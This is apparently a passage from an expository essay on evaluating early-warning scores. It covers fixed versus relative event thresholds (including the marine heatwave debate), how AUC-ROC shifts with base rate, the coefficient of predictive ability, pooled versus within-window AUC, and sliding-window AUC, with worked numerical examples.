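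Even the smaller ratio depends on the event threshold. Requiring 200 papers instead of 100 raises it from 3.2 to 5.0 for the same lists, and across nine variants of the rule it ranges from 2.5 to 5.0. Gracia gives the detector's results for each year but the chance level only for all six years together. The detector found 12 champions in 2017 and 13 in 2022. Since champions had become rarer overall, the 2022 result may be considerably better, but it is impossible to tell without the chance level for each year.

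These results are weak evidence about future performance. Gracia developed the detector with the outcomes already known, has a financial interest in the company that sells its lists, and doesn't publish how it works. To allow a stricter test, Gracia has sealed six newer lists with cryptographic fingerprints, which make later changes detectable, and will judge them in early 2029 and early 2030.

The other study, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, covers 80,814 papers from five AI conferences. An event is a topic whose yearly number of papers in 2023–2025 peaks at three or more times its 2022 level. The warning rule flags a topic if it meets four conditions:

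- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

Khanbayov and Kurban set these cut-offs using data from 2017–2021 and applied them to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022:

| | Tripled | Did not triple | Total |
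|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

The precision is 27% and the true positive rate is 63%, with a base rate of 13.5%. Flagging 71 topics at random would have caught nine or ten of the 30 events instead of 19.

The test wasn't completely independent of the design, even though the cut-offs were frozen. Khanbayov and Kurban chose the four conditions after studying five past successes, including large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting (a way of representing scenes), both of which surged during the 2023–2025 test window. The result also covers only one window, so it can't show whether the rule works equally well when the base rate changes.

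The event definition, a tripling of a topic's paper count, stayed the same but was much easier to meet between 2022 and 2025 than between 2019 and 2022, because the field grew faster. The five conferences published 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic with a constant share of papers would have grown 2.3-fold, and it needed only a one-third increase in its share to triple. Between 2019 and 2022 the total grew 1.6-fold, so tripling required a topic's share to rise by almost 90%. Khanbayov and Kurban say that comparing each topic with its own past avoids dependence on the field's overall growth, but the comparison still depends on it.

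### The dispute over marine heatwaves

Ocean scientists have argued about whether to keep the definition of a marine heatwave fixed. Most define one as at least five days in a row above the 90th percentile of temperature for that place and time of year, often calculated from 1982–2011 data. As the oceans warm, more and more days exceed that threshold.

In *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023) proposed reserving "marine heatwave" for temperatures that are extreme relative to a baseline that moves with the warming. With a fixed baseline, the Gulf of Maine was in a heatwave for more than 80% of 2021. They argue that "extreme" loses its meaning if it describes most of the year, and that people may stop paying attention. Fishing crews might stop fishing during a brief heatwave, but move to new grounds or catch other species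 if the water stays warm. Amaya and colleagues would call the long-term trend and temporary spikes together "total heat exposure". They accept that a fixed threshold suits species such as corals, which suffer severely once the water reaches a particular temperature.

Alex Sen Gupta and others replied in *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up* (2023) that the fixed definition reflects the increasingly frequent and devastating damage to marine life. They argued that a moving baseline can't show the growing risk from climate change and could give the false impression that extremes and their effects will hardly change. According to *Projecting Impacts of Marine Heatwaves and Their Effects on Long‐Term Changes*, studies with a fixed baseline project almost permanent heatwaves in most of the ocean by 2070 if emissions stay high, while those with a moving baseline project only minor changes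 over the century.

Members of both camps then wrote a joint review, *Baseline matters* (Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which found that 96 of the first 100 results of a literature search used only a fixed baseline. Reports of mass deaths, coral bleaching and closed fisheries have become more common, as have heatwaves under the fixed definition. Heatwaves don't show this increase when the warming trend is removed. The match only weakly supports the fixed definition, because anything else that rose over the same decades, including the amount of monitoring, would match too.

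The review also describes two ways of allowing for warming. A detrended baseline removes the long-term rise in average temperature but keeps any increase in variability, so heatwaves become more frequent if temperatures vary more. A shifting baseline recalculates the percentile from a recent period, such as the previous 30 years, so it also adjusts for changes in variability. In the review's simulated warming ocean, the share of heatwave days under a shifting baseline rises from about 15% to 20% between 1931 and 2100, instead of staying at 10%, because the baseline lags behind the accelerating warming.

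The choice of baseline also affects how good the forecasts look. Jacox, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Global seasonal forecasts of marine heatwaves*, tested 73 forecasts from six climate models over 1991–2020 using both fixed thresholds and detrended temperatures. With fixed thresholds, heatwaves became two to three times as frequent over the 30 years, and the share of correct forecasts fell. An index based only on the true and false positive rates showed no long-term trend, so the forecasts had not become worse. The decline is expected when the base rate rises, because random forecasts that predict heatwaves as often as they occur are right 82% of the time at a base rate of 10%, but only 68% of the time at 20%.

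An outdated reference can have the opposite effect and make forecasts look too good. Jacox and colleagues calculate Brier skill against a constant forecast of 10%, which suits their detrended data because 10% of months are heatwaves by definition. If warming raised the base rate to 20%, that reference would score 0.17, while a constant forecast of 20% would score 0.16. The 20% forecast would appear to have 6% skill even though it doesn't distinguish one month from another. Smith and colleagues likewise warn that a warming trend can make forecasts with a fixed baseline appear more skillful than they are.

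### The reply from defenders of relative definitions

Defenders of relative definitions answer that a fixed threshold does not guarantee a fixed amount of harm. Haiden made this argument about wind, because people build for the winds they are used to. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about marine life. Species with short generations may adapt to gradual warming, so a fixed baseline would exaggerate their future risk. Long-lived species are more likely to suffer the harm that a fixed baseline predicts.

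Harm may also depend on something that neither definition measures. In *Parrotfish demonstrate little behavioural shift during marine heatwaves*, Bez Golanski, Pickholtz and colleagues (2026) tracked 32 parrotfish in the northern Red Sea and found almost no change in their behavior during heatwaves, whether they used a fixed or a detrended baseline. In 2017 many parrotfish there died during a period when the water warmed unusually fast but wasn't hot enough for long enough to qualify as a heatwave. Bez Golanski and colleagues say it is still unclear which definition best predicts how animals will respond. The claimed advantage of a fixed threshold holds only if someone has shown that crossing it causes damage.

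A fixed definition can also make AUC impossible to calculate. If every month in a test window is a heatwave, there are no non-events to compare with the events. Supporters of fixed definitions can raise the threshold, and some ocean scientists already use higher categories of heatwave that remain rare as the water warms. But the tester then has to rescore past windows with the higher threshold, and those windows may then contain too few events to be useful.

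Defenders of relative definitions can accept that users need to know when risk is rising, but still object to using one number to measure both that rise and the quality of the ranking. A tester could use the worst 5% of outcomes to judge whether the score picks out the right units, and also publish the share of units that lost more than 10%. According to Smith and colleagues, the World Meteorological Organization recommends a similar combination for climate extremes, with a reference period updated every ten years for current conditions and a fixed one, 1961–1990, for long-term comparisons.

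## How AUC-ROC changes when the event becomes rarer

The 1,000 units had 15 events in the calm year and 122 in the recession, with the event threshold fixed at a 10% loss in both years. Whether a tester can compare the two years' AUCs depends on why the number of events changed.

Suppose a credit agency records every firm that fails but only a random one in ten of those that survive. If 5% of firms fail, failures make up 34% of the agency's data. Leaving out survivors at random changes only the ratio of failures to survivors, so the expected AUC stays the same.

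A recession makes losses more severe. Units that would have lost 8% now lose 11% and cross the threshold, so the events include many more moderate losses and the non-events lie closer to the threshold. This changes the mix of units in each class, so the AUC can change too.

Geneticists encounter both changes when they test how well genes predict disease. Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, note that the AUC is about the same whether a study has equal numbers of patients and healthy people or the natural proportions, but show that it depends on how common the disease is in the population. In their model, people fall ill when an underlying liability passes a threshold, which is higher for rarer diseases. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) also finds that a risk model's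 AUC depends strongly on the average risk in the population.

Medical researchers call changes of this kind the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) simulated a disease defined by a fixed threshold on a continuous trait that a test measures with some error. When they lowered the trait's average, the disease became rarer and the true and false positive rates both fell. The rates also depended on how many people were close to the threshold. With 20% of people ill, the test caught 85% of cases when many people were close to it and 98% when few were. Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which found a statistically significant link between a disease's frequency and the true or false positive rate.

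### The size of the effect

A simple model shows how far the AUC can move. Let the score X and the severity Y follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among cases of severity y, scores are normal with mean ry and variance 1 − r². Now take an event with severity Y₁, above the event threshold, and a non-event with severity Y₀, below it. The difference between their scores is normal with mean r(Y₁ − Y₀) and variance 2(1 − r²), so the event has the higher score with probability

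Φ(r(Y₁ − Y₀) / √(2(1 − r²))),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The AUC is the average of this probability over all pairs of an event and a non-event. Wang and Chang (2011), in *Evaluating the diagnostic powers of variables and their linear combinations*, derive an equivalent expression and stress that the AUC is a function of the event threshold.

For r = 0.5 the probability is Φ(0.408 × (Y₁ − Y₀)). If the event is two standard deviations more severe than the non-event, it has the higher score 79% of the time. If the two differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the figure is 52%, barely better than chance. The AUC depends on how many pairs are of each kind:

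| Base rate | Mean severity of events | Mean severity of non-events | Non-events within half a standard deviation of the threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | −0.80 | 38% | 0.730 |
| 5% | 2.06 | −0.11 | 8% | 0.795 |
| 1% | 2.67 | −0.03 | 2% | 0.845 |

When half the cases are events, the threshold falls where cases are most concentrated, so many events and non-events have nearly the same severity and the score barely separates them. At a base rate of 1%, almost all non-events are ordinary cases far below the threshold. It is easier to distinguish a catastrophic year from an ordinary one than a slightly bad year from a slightly good one, so the AUC rises even though the correlation is still 0.5.

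These values are easy to check. For a base rate of 50%, Gneiting and Walz (2021), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, give an exact formula, which with angles in degrees is 1/2 + arcsin(r/√2)/90. For r = 0.5 it gives 0.730. For other base rates, let q be the probability that a random event outscores a case drawn at random from the whole window. That case is another event with probability π, the base rate, and then each of the two is equally likely to have the higher score. Therefore q = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC, or

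AUC = (q − π/2) / (1 − π).

In this model, q is the average of Φ(rY₁/√(2 − r²)) over the events alone. Numerically, q is 0.7799 at a base rate of 5% and 0.8415 at 1%, which gives AUCs of 0.795 and 0.845.

Wray and colleagues' estimates for real diseases also give a higher AUC for the rarer disease. They put the heritability of type 2 diabetes at 0.60, with 3% of people affected, and one of their two estimates for bipolar disorder has the same heritability with 0.45% affected. A genetic test that explained a quarter of the heritable variation would have an AUC of 0.75 for diabetes and 0.80 for bipolar disorder. The AUC rises because patients with a rarer disease have more extreme genetic liability. Wray and colleagues instead say that more of the people with high liability are ill when the disease is rare, but their own example contradicts this. When the share of people affected falls from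 50% to 1%, the share of patients with high liability rises from 26% to 99%, while the share of high-liability people who are ill falls from nearly all to about 8%.

### Fixed thresholds and fixed shares

For the 1,000 units, suppose the score's correlation with losses is 0.5 in every year and the recession adds the same loss to every unit. The expected AUCs are:

| | Calm year | Typical year | Recession |
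|---|---|---|---|
| Events if losses above 10% count | 15 | 48 | 122 |
| AUC if losses above 10% count | 0.833 | 0.796 | 0.764 |
| AUC if the worst 5% count | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.795 |

With the fixed threshold, the score appears to deteriorate in the recession, when users need it most. The correlation would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.63 for the recession's AUC to match the calm year's. The effect can also hide a real decline. If the correlation were 0.5 in the recession and 0.38 in the calm year that followed, both years would have an AUC of 0.764.

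Smaller changes in the base rate affect the AUC less. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) calculates a skill score from the AUC for weather above the 99th percentile of 1990–2020. If a changing climate raised the share of such events from 1% to 2%, the AUC of a forecast with a correlation of 0.5 would fall by about 0.02.

A tester who wants to keep the fixed threshold can try to correct for the base rate. Wray and colleagues do this for genetic tests, working back from the AUC and the frequency of the disease to the share of variation that the test explains. For the model used here, a close approximation is

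r² = 2Q² / (d² + Q²(2 − V)),

where Q is the number for which Φ(Q) equals the AUC, d is the difference in mean severity between events and non-events, and V is the sum of the variances of severity within the two classes. Severity is in standard deviations of the whole window. In the recession, d is 1.89 and V is 0.86, and an AUC of 0.764 gives r = 0.50. In the calm year, d is 2.56 and V is 1.02, and an AUC of 0.833 also gives r = 0.50. The correction shows that the score has not changed, but it relies on the joint normal distribution.

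### When rarer events are harder to rank

Rarer events can be easier or harder to predict, depending on the distribution of the data. Hallerberg and Kantz (2008), in *When are Extreme Events the better predictable, the larger they are?*, generated series of ten million independent random numbers and used each number to predict whether the next would exceed it by a given amount. The current number helps somewhat, because a large increase is more likely after a low value. When the numbers were normally distributed, larger and therefore rarer increases were easier to predict, as judged by the ROC curve. With an exponential distribution, size made no clear difference. With a power-law distribution, in which huge values are much more common, larger increases were harder to predict, because a very large increase happens when the next number is enormous, and the current number gives no information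 about that.

The first two patterns also appeared in measurements of a turbulent jet of air. Changes in its speed over 144 time steps were close to normally distributed, and the ROC curves for different event sizes were clearly separate. Over 10 steps, the changes were closer to exponentially distributed, and the curves almost coincided.

An early-warning score's AUC can fall as the event becomes rarer if the worst outcomes have different causes from the rest. Suppose fires destroy 1% of the units at random each year, while the other units follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.5. If the worst 5% of outcomes count as events, a fifth of the events are fires and the AUC is about 0.74. If only the worst 1% count, all the events are fires and the AUC is 0.5.

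Fires can also change the AUC from year to year even when the share of events is constant. If they destroyed 3% of the units the following year, 30 of the 50 worst outcomes would be fires and the AUC would drop to about 0.63. The score would be less useful for finding the worst-hit units, but it would rank all the other losses as well as before. A fixed share therefore removes the effect of a general rise or fall in severity only if the joint distribution of scores and severities otherwise keeps its shape.

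In weather data, AUC often rises as the event threshold increases and events become rarer. In *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013), one forecast for Hannover used only today's temperature, relative to the seasonal average, to predict whether tomorrow's would exceed a threshold. The same method tended to have a higher AUC at higher thresholds. The paper recommends ROC curves for comparing events with different base rates because the curves don't explicitly depend on the base rate. But raising the threshold also changes which days count as events, so a higher AUC doesn't show that the method is better suited to extremes.

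The Brier skill of the same forecasts tended to zero at very high thresholds. The paper suggests that the two measures disagree because AUC ignores calibration errors. That can't be the whole explanation, since the forecasts based on today's temperature were almost perfectly calibrated. Brier skill also shrinks when events become rarer, even if the true and false positive rates stay the same.

In *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems*, Bódai (2014) also found that exceedances of higher thresholds were easier to predict in a simplified model of the atmosphere, but argued that this is typical of such systems rather than universal.

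*The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) reports that the AUC of single temperature forecasts generally falls as the event becomes more extreme. This apparent exception has a simpler cause. A single forecast becomes a yes or no once the tester compares it with the event threshold, whereas a set of forecasts gives a probability. The single forecast's ROC curve therefore has only one point between the two corners.

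The normal model with r = 0.5 shows how much this matters. Suppose the forecaster raises as many alarms as there are events:

| Base rate | AUC of the full score | Share of events with an alarm | AUC of the yes-or-no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.730 | 67% | 0.667 |
| 5% | 0.795 | 24% | 0.602 |
| 1% | 0.845 | 13% | 0.560 |

At a base rate of 1%, 87% of the events get no alarm and so tie with nearly all the non-events, even though most of these events had fairly high scores. The AUC falls because converting the scores to alarm or no alarm discards that information. Testers comparing windows should therefore calculate the AUC from the full score for every window.

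### Using every event threshold

Gneiting and Walz use every event threshold instead of choosing one. They start with the lowest threshold that separates the outcomes into two classes and draw the ROC curve, then repeat this at each higher observed outcome. They call the sequence of curves a ROC movie. A weighted average of the curves is the universal ROC curve, and the area under it is the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA).

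Four units are enough for an example. Suppose they lose 1%, 2%, 5% and 12% of their income, and their scores are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. There are three ways to divide them into events and non-events:

| Losses that count as events | AUC | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or more | 2/3 | 0.3 |
| 5% or more | 1 | 0.4 |
| 12% or more | 2/3 | 0.3 |

The CPA is 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.8. When no outcomes tie, each threshold's weight is proportional to the number of events times the number of non-events, so thresholds near the median outcome get the most weight.

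With these weights, the CPA also equals the share of pairs of units in which the unit with the larger loss has the higher score, where each pair counts in proportion to the difference in rank between its two losses. Here the score misorders two pairs, but the losses in each pair are adjacent in rank, so the two pairs account for only 2 of the 10 points available.

If there are no ties among the scores or among the outcomes, the CPA equals (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. This is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the scores and the ranks of the outcomes. In the example, ρ is 0.6, which again gives a CPA of 0.8. For the normal model, ρ = arcsin(r/2)/30, with the angle in degrees, so a correlation of r = 0.5 gives ρ = 0.483 and a CPA of 0.741. The CPA is the same in the calm year, the typical year and the recession because adding the same loss to every unit doesn't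 change the ranks.

Gneiting and Walz used the CPA to track ECMWF's forecasts of temperature, wind and rain from 2007 to 2018. They compared the forecasts with later weather data for 55,521 grid boxes covering Europe, in overlapping twelve-month windows of about 20 million cases each. The CPA of the forecasts improved steadily, while the CPA of a benchmark forecast that repeats the latest observation fluctuated around a constant level. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from weather that was easier to predict.

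The CPA needs a measured outcome. If the data record only whether an event happened, the CPA equals the AUC, and changes in severity affect both in the same way. The CPA also uses only the ranks of the outcomes, so, like a percentile definition, it does not show how many units lost more than 10%.

### What the average leaves out at the extreme

The main weakness of the CPA for rare events is that it gives them very little weight. When there are many distinct outcomes, the thresholds at which at most 5% of cases count as events together receive 0.7% of the weight, and those at which at most 1% do receive 0.03%.

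Suppose the ten hardest-hit of the 1,000 units received random scores, while the others kept scores with a correlation of 0.5. The AUC for the worst 1% would fall from 0.845 to about 0.5, so the score would be useless for finding those units. The CPA would fall only from 0.741 to about 0.73, and a tester who relied on it would probably attribute such a small change to chance.

Wang and Chang propose a similar average in which the tester chooses the weights. A tester interested in rare events could spread the weights evenly over thresholds between the worst 10% and the worst 1% of losses. Setting the range by percentile matters because an average over a fixed range of losses would change with severity, as a single AUC does. The narrower range also relies on fewer events, so the result is less certain. Gneiting and Walz suggest plotting the AUC against the event threshold when particular thresholds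 matter. The plot would show whether a score works well for moderate losses but fails for the largest.

Even an AUC calculated only for extreme events gives little information about how well the alarms match them. In *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*, Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021) measure this as the share of mistakes among all cases with an alarm, an event or both. Perfect alarms score 0, and never issuing an alarm scores 1. In the normal model with r = 0.5 and as many alarms as events, the measure is 0.50 at a base rate of 50%, 0.86 at 5% and 0.93 at 1%. As events become rarer still, it approaches 1, the value for never issuing an alarm, even though the AUC of the same score approaches 1, the value for a perfect ranking.

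## Pooling the test windows or scoring each one separately

A tester with results from several windows can calculate one pooled AUC from all the cases, or a within-window AUC for each window. Pooling provides a larger sample when events are rare, since ten windows with five events each become one sample with 50. However, the pooled AUC also compares cases from different windows, and those comparisons can give a useless score a high AUC or a good score an AUC near 0.5.

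### A useless score with a pooled AUC of 0.75

Suppose 1% of 1,000 units have an event in the first window and 20% of 1,000 units have one in the second. Within each window the scores are unrelated to the events, so both within-window AUCs are 0.5. But every unit in the second window has a higher score than every unit in the first, perhaps because one of the inputs is a price index that has risen in the meantime. The pairs are:

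| Event from | Non-event from | Pairs | Pairs in which the event has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First window | First window | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | 4,950 |
| Second window | Second window | 200 × 800 = 160,000 | 80,000 |
| Second window | First window | 200 × 990 = 198,000 | 198,000 |
| First window | Second window | 10 × 800 = 8,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 375,900 | 282,950 |

The pooled AUC is 282,950/375,900, or 0.75. More than half the pairs compare units from different windows, and in 96% of those pairs the event comes from the second window, where all the scores are higher.

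The 198,000 pairs in the third row provide little evidence because they all follow from the single fact that scores and events both rose between the two windows. If the price index had fallen instead, the pooled AUC would have been 0.25.

*ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a similar example on a map and calls it Simpson's paradox, a pattern that appears in combined data but not in the separate parts. Points lie evenly within each of two parts of a square, but more densely in one part than in the other. The horizontal coordinate has an AUC of 0.73 for the whole square, but only 0.47 and 0.50 within the two parts.

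### A good score with a pooled AUC of 0.38

Now suppose the score has an AUC of 0.8 in both windows, but the forecaster switches from a scale of 1–100 to probabilities below 1 before the second window. Every unit in the second window then has a lower score than every unit in the first. The event has the higher score in 80% of the 169,900 pairs within windows, but in only 8,000 of the 206,000 pairs between windows. The pooled AUC is 0.38, which is worse than chance.

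Pooled AUC can be far lower than the AUC within each window even if the base rate never changes. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks perfectly within each group but places every member of a group above all members of the group before. With K groups of equal size and equal base rate, the score's pooled AUC is 1/2 + 1/(2K), or 0.55 for ten test windows. One in ten pairs of an event and a non-event comes from a single window, and all of these are ranked correctly, but only half of the pairs that span two windows are.

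Movahhedrad and colleagues also looked for such reversals in real data, using 35 measures of uncertainty for 11,019 language-model answers to four sets of questions. In the half of the data they held back for confirmation, they found 66 comparisons in which one measure had the higher AUC within all four sets but the lower AUC for some mixture of them. All 66 reversals disappeared when they converted each measure's scores to ranks within each set, using a conversion worked out on the other half of the data.

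A tester can also replace each score with its percentile rank within its window before pooling. The useless score would then have a pooled AUC of 0.5. The good score's pooled AUC would be 0.77 instead of 0.80, because an event's percentile rank depends partly on how many other events are in its window. Ranking also removes any information in the scores about which window is more dangerous.

### Hamill and Juras's two islands

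Weather forecasters have run into this problem. In 2000, Thomas Hamill and others published a ROC curve for forecasts of wind speed five days ahead that indicated much more skill than experience suggested. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, propose an explanation for such results. If the usual frequency of an event varies among the samples, that variation alone raises the forecast's score on many measures of skill.

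They tested the idea on an imaginary planet with two islands. Daily temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other. An event is a day with a temperature above zero. Each day's forecast probability is the share of 100 random draws from the island's own climate that are above zero. The forecasts contain no information about any particular day, so their skill should be zero.

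Hamill and Juras pooled 40,000 days from each island and calculated three measures:

- the ROC skill score, which is 2 × AUC − 1
- the Brier skill score, with the pooled base rate as the reference
- the equitable threat score, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, after subtracting the hits expected by chance from both

All three measures rose as α increased. With α = 1, for example, the event occurs on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. The AUC is 0.5 on each island, but the pooled AUC is 0.84, which gives a ROC skill score of 0.68. The Brier skill score is about 0.46 and the equitable threat score about 0.30. When α is very large, any forecast looks nearly perfect, so the measures can hardly distinguish a good forecasting system from a mediocre one.

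In a second experiment, an event was a temperature above 2, and both islands had a mean temperature of zero. Forecasts were still worthless on the first island but had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcomes on the second. Hamill and Juras increased the standard deviation of the second island's temperatures from 1 to 3, which raised its base rate from 2.9% to 26%. The correlation stayed the same, yet all three pooled measures rose. The pooled equitable threat score rose from 0.19, about halfway between the two islands' own scores, to 0.50, close to the second island's 0.53. By then the second island accounted for more than 98% of the hits. If the good forecasts had been on the first island, pooling would have understated the average skill.

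Their real example uses forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours across the contiguous United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. The pooled equitable threat score was about 0.415. When they divided the country into six categories by how often such rain falls and averaged the six scores, the average was about 0.28. The example doesn't include the AUC, so it doesn't show how much pooling inflates the AUC of real forecasts. Pooling also gives more weight to rainy places, where the forecasts had higher scores, so not all of the gap comes from crediting skill that doesn't exist.

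Hamill and Juras recommend calculating each measure separately for samples with similar base rates and, if a single figure is needed, averaging the results, weighted by the number of cases. They also advise checking that a forecast of the usual frequency has zero skill. A tester can check this by scoring every unit with its window's base rate. In the example with base rates of 1% and 20%, this forecast has a pooled AUC of 0.75, although a forecast with no skill should have an AUC of 0.5.

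One objection is that the pooled measures are correct relative to a combined climate. In slides with the same title as the paper, Hamill and Juras reply that a tester can calculate them this way but shouldn't, because the varying climate is a hidden variable that leads to false conclusions and makes real differences in skill harder to see.

### Events defined by local percentiles

Their other remedy is to define events so that the base rate is the same everywhere. If an event is a temperature above the island's own median, it occurs on half the days on both islands, and the random forecasts show no skill even after pooling.

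The same remedy works for the 1,000 units. If the worst 5% in each window count as events, each window has 50 events and 950 non-events. The useless score with higher values in the second window then ranks 47,500 of the between-window pairs correctly and 47,500 incorrectly, so its pooled AUC is 0.5.

Even when base rates are equal, pooling can lower a good score's AUC if the score's scale changes between windows. A score with an AUC of 0.8 in each of two equally sized windows would have a pooled AUC of 0.65 if all its values in the second window were lower than all its values in the first. Hamill and Juras also acknowledge that redefining the event may leave the researcher's original question unanswered.

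### When pooling is the right test

The choice depends on which cases the user has to compare. An agency that inspects 100 firms every year never chooses between a firm on this year's list and one on last year's, so only the ranking within each year matters. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) makes the same argument about hospitals. Doctors decide whom to treat within one hospital, so a risk model should distinguish between patients within that hospital.

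A relief fund that can carry money over from one year to the next needs to know whether this year's cases are in more danger than last year's, and so does anyone who uses the same alarm threshold every year. For these users, the test should therefore include pairs of cases from different windows. Movahhedrad and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that averages of within-group AUCs suit rankings used only within groups, while pooled AUC suits a common score that ranks cases across groups.

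Even then, a pooled AUC of 0.75 doesn't show whether the score is good at identifying dangerous years or vulnerable units. The two kinds of skill can be separated with the formula

pooled AUC = Σ (share of all pairs with the event from window g and the non-event from window h) × A(g, h),

where the sum covers every combination of windows and A(g, h) is the share of those pairs in which the event has the higher score. *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020) gives the version for two groups. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (2022) displays the values of A as a grid, using loans of different grades. For the useless score, the grid is:

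| | Non-event from first window | Non-event from second window |
|---|---|---|
| Event from first window | 0.5 | 0 |
| Event from second window | 1 | 0.5 |

The diagonal contains the within-window AUCs, which show that the score can't rank units. The other two cells depend mainly on the difference in level between the windows. For a good score, those cells would also depend on how well it ranks units, so they don't measure only skill between windows.

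A simpler report would list each window's average score, base rate and within-window AUC, much as Gracia listed the topic detector's successes year by year. Readers could then see whether the average score rises in years with more events. They could also see how few years there are to judge by, which is easy to miss when a pooled AUC is computed from hundreds of thousands of pairs.

### Averaging the windows

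A tester who wants one figure for skill within windows can average the within-window AUCs, but the result depends on the weights. Suppose the AUC is 0.60 in the calm year, 0.75 in the typical year and 0.85 in the recession, with 15, 48 and 122 events among the 1,000 units:

| Weights | Calm year | Typical year | Recession | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Number of events | 8% | 26% | 66% | 0.80 |
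| Number of pairs | 9% | 27% | 64% | 0.80 |

The simple mean gives each year equal weight. Weighting by events gives the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event from the same year. Weighting by pairs gives the share of all same-year pairs of an event and a non-event in which the event has the higher score. The last two nearly agree here because the number of non-events varies little from year to year. They differ more when windows differ in size, since a window with twice as many units and the same base rate has twice as many events but four times as many pairs.

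Weighting by events or pairs also makes the average depend on the base rate. If the recession had produced 60 events instead of 122, the event-weighted average would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.78 without any change in the three AUCs. The simple mean would have stayed at 0.73, so it is better for comparing one set of equally long windows with another. However, it gives a year with very few events, and therefore a very uncertain AUC, as much weight as any other.

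Van Klaveren and colleagues show how much the weights can matter. They tested a model of the risk of death after brain injury on 2,081 patients in 35 European hospitals, using the concordance index, a version of AUC that also accounts for how soon patients die. Equal weights gave an average of 0.75, while inverse-variance weights, which give precise estimates more influence, gave 0.84. One hospital with few patients pulled the second average up because its estimated error was unusually small. Single hospitals also dominated other averages. One had 494 of the patients, and another had 107 of the 553 deaths.

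They recommend considering a random-effects average, which allows the true AUC to differ between hospitals. This gave a mean of 0.77 and a 95% prediction interval of 0.60 to 0.95 for another hospital. For successive test windows, such an interval would estimate how well the score will rank cases next time, which is what users care about most. But it assumes that the next window resembles a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones, which a trend would violate. It also needs more than a handful of windows, because with only three the formula multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 2 or so.

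*The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* proposes estimating each group's concordance from a model fitted to all the groups together when the groups are small. In simulations where the groups truly differed, these estimates were biased but varied less than the ordinary concordance index, and their overall error was generally lower.

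### Sliding windows

When cases arrive one at a time, as with card payments or sensor readings, a tester can calculate the AUC for the most recent cases and update it after each new one. Computer scientists call this prequential AUC, from "predictive" and "sequential". *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) uses a sliding window of 500 cases.

When a case enters or leaves the window, the AUC can be updated by counting only the pairs that include that case. In the six-case example from earlier, the event has the higher score in 7 of 8 pairs. If the non-event with a score of 0.8 leaves the window, one correct and one incorrect pair are removed, and all 6 remaining pairs are correct. If an event with a score of 0.25 then arrives, it outranks two of the three remaining non-events, and the AUC becomes 8/9. In *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time*, Tatti (2021) stores the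 scores in a search tree that keeps running counts of events and non-events, so the time for each exact update grows only with the logarithm of the window's size.

The inventors of prequential AUC tested it on artificial streams with different class ratios. AUC was high both in a stream with 50% events and in one with 1%, but the true positive rate was lower in the second. AUC also stayed steady when the common class suddenly became the rare one. But it did change in a stream where the ratio of events to non-events jumped from 1:1 to 1:100 and then to 1:10. This is consistent with the invariance of AUC, because the classifiers kept learning from the stream, so a change in the ratio could also change their scores.

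A sliding window can reproduce the pooling problem on a small scale. Suppose the 2,000 units with base rates of 1% and 20% arrive one after another and the window holds 1,000. The AUC starts at about 0.5 and climbs to about 0.83 when a fifth of the units in the window come from the second period. It then falls to about 0.75 when half do, and returns to 0.5 when all do. A chart of the AUC would appear to show a temporary improvement, even though the score was useless throughout.

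### Windows without events

A window without events has no pairs of events and non-events to compare, so its AUC is undefined. If cases are independent and the base rate is 0.2%, about 37% of 500-case windows contain no events. The Early Warning Project's ranking would have no AUC for a year without a new mass killing. In a year with one, the AUC is the share of other countries ranked below the affected country. If that country were ranked 17th out of 160, the AUC would be 143/159, or 0.90.

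Software may report a number even for a window without events, where AUC is undefined. The original algorithm for prequential AUC assigns such a window a value of 1, and its inventors warn that this can inflate the average. In one of their examples, every non-event has a higher score than every event, so the AUC for the whole stream is 0. But if all the non-events arrive first, the average over sliding windows of two cases is 0.93. They advise making the window large enough that it always contains at least one event, which would have required more than 700 cases in one of their streams.

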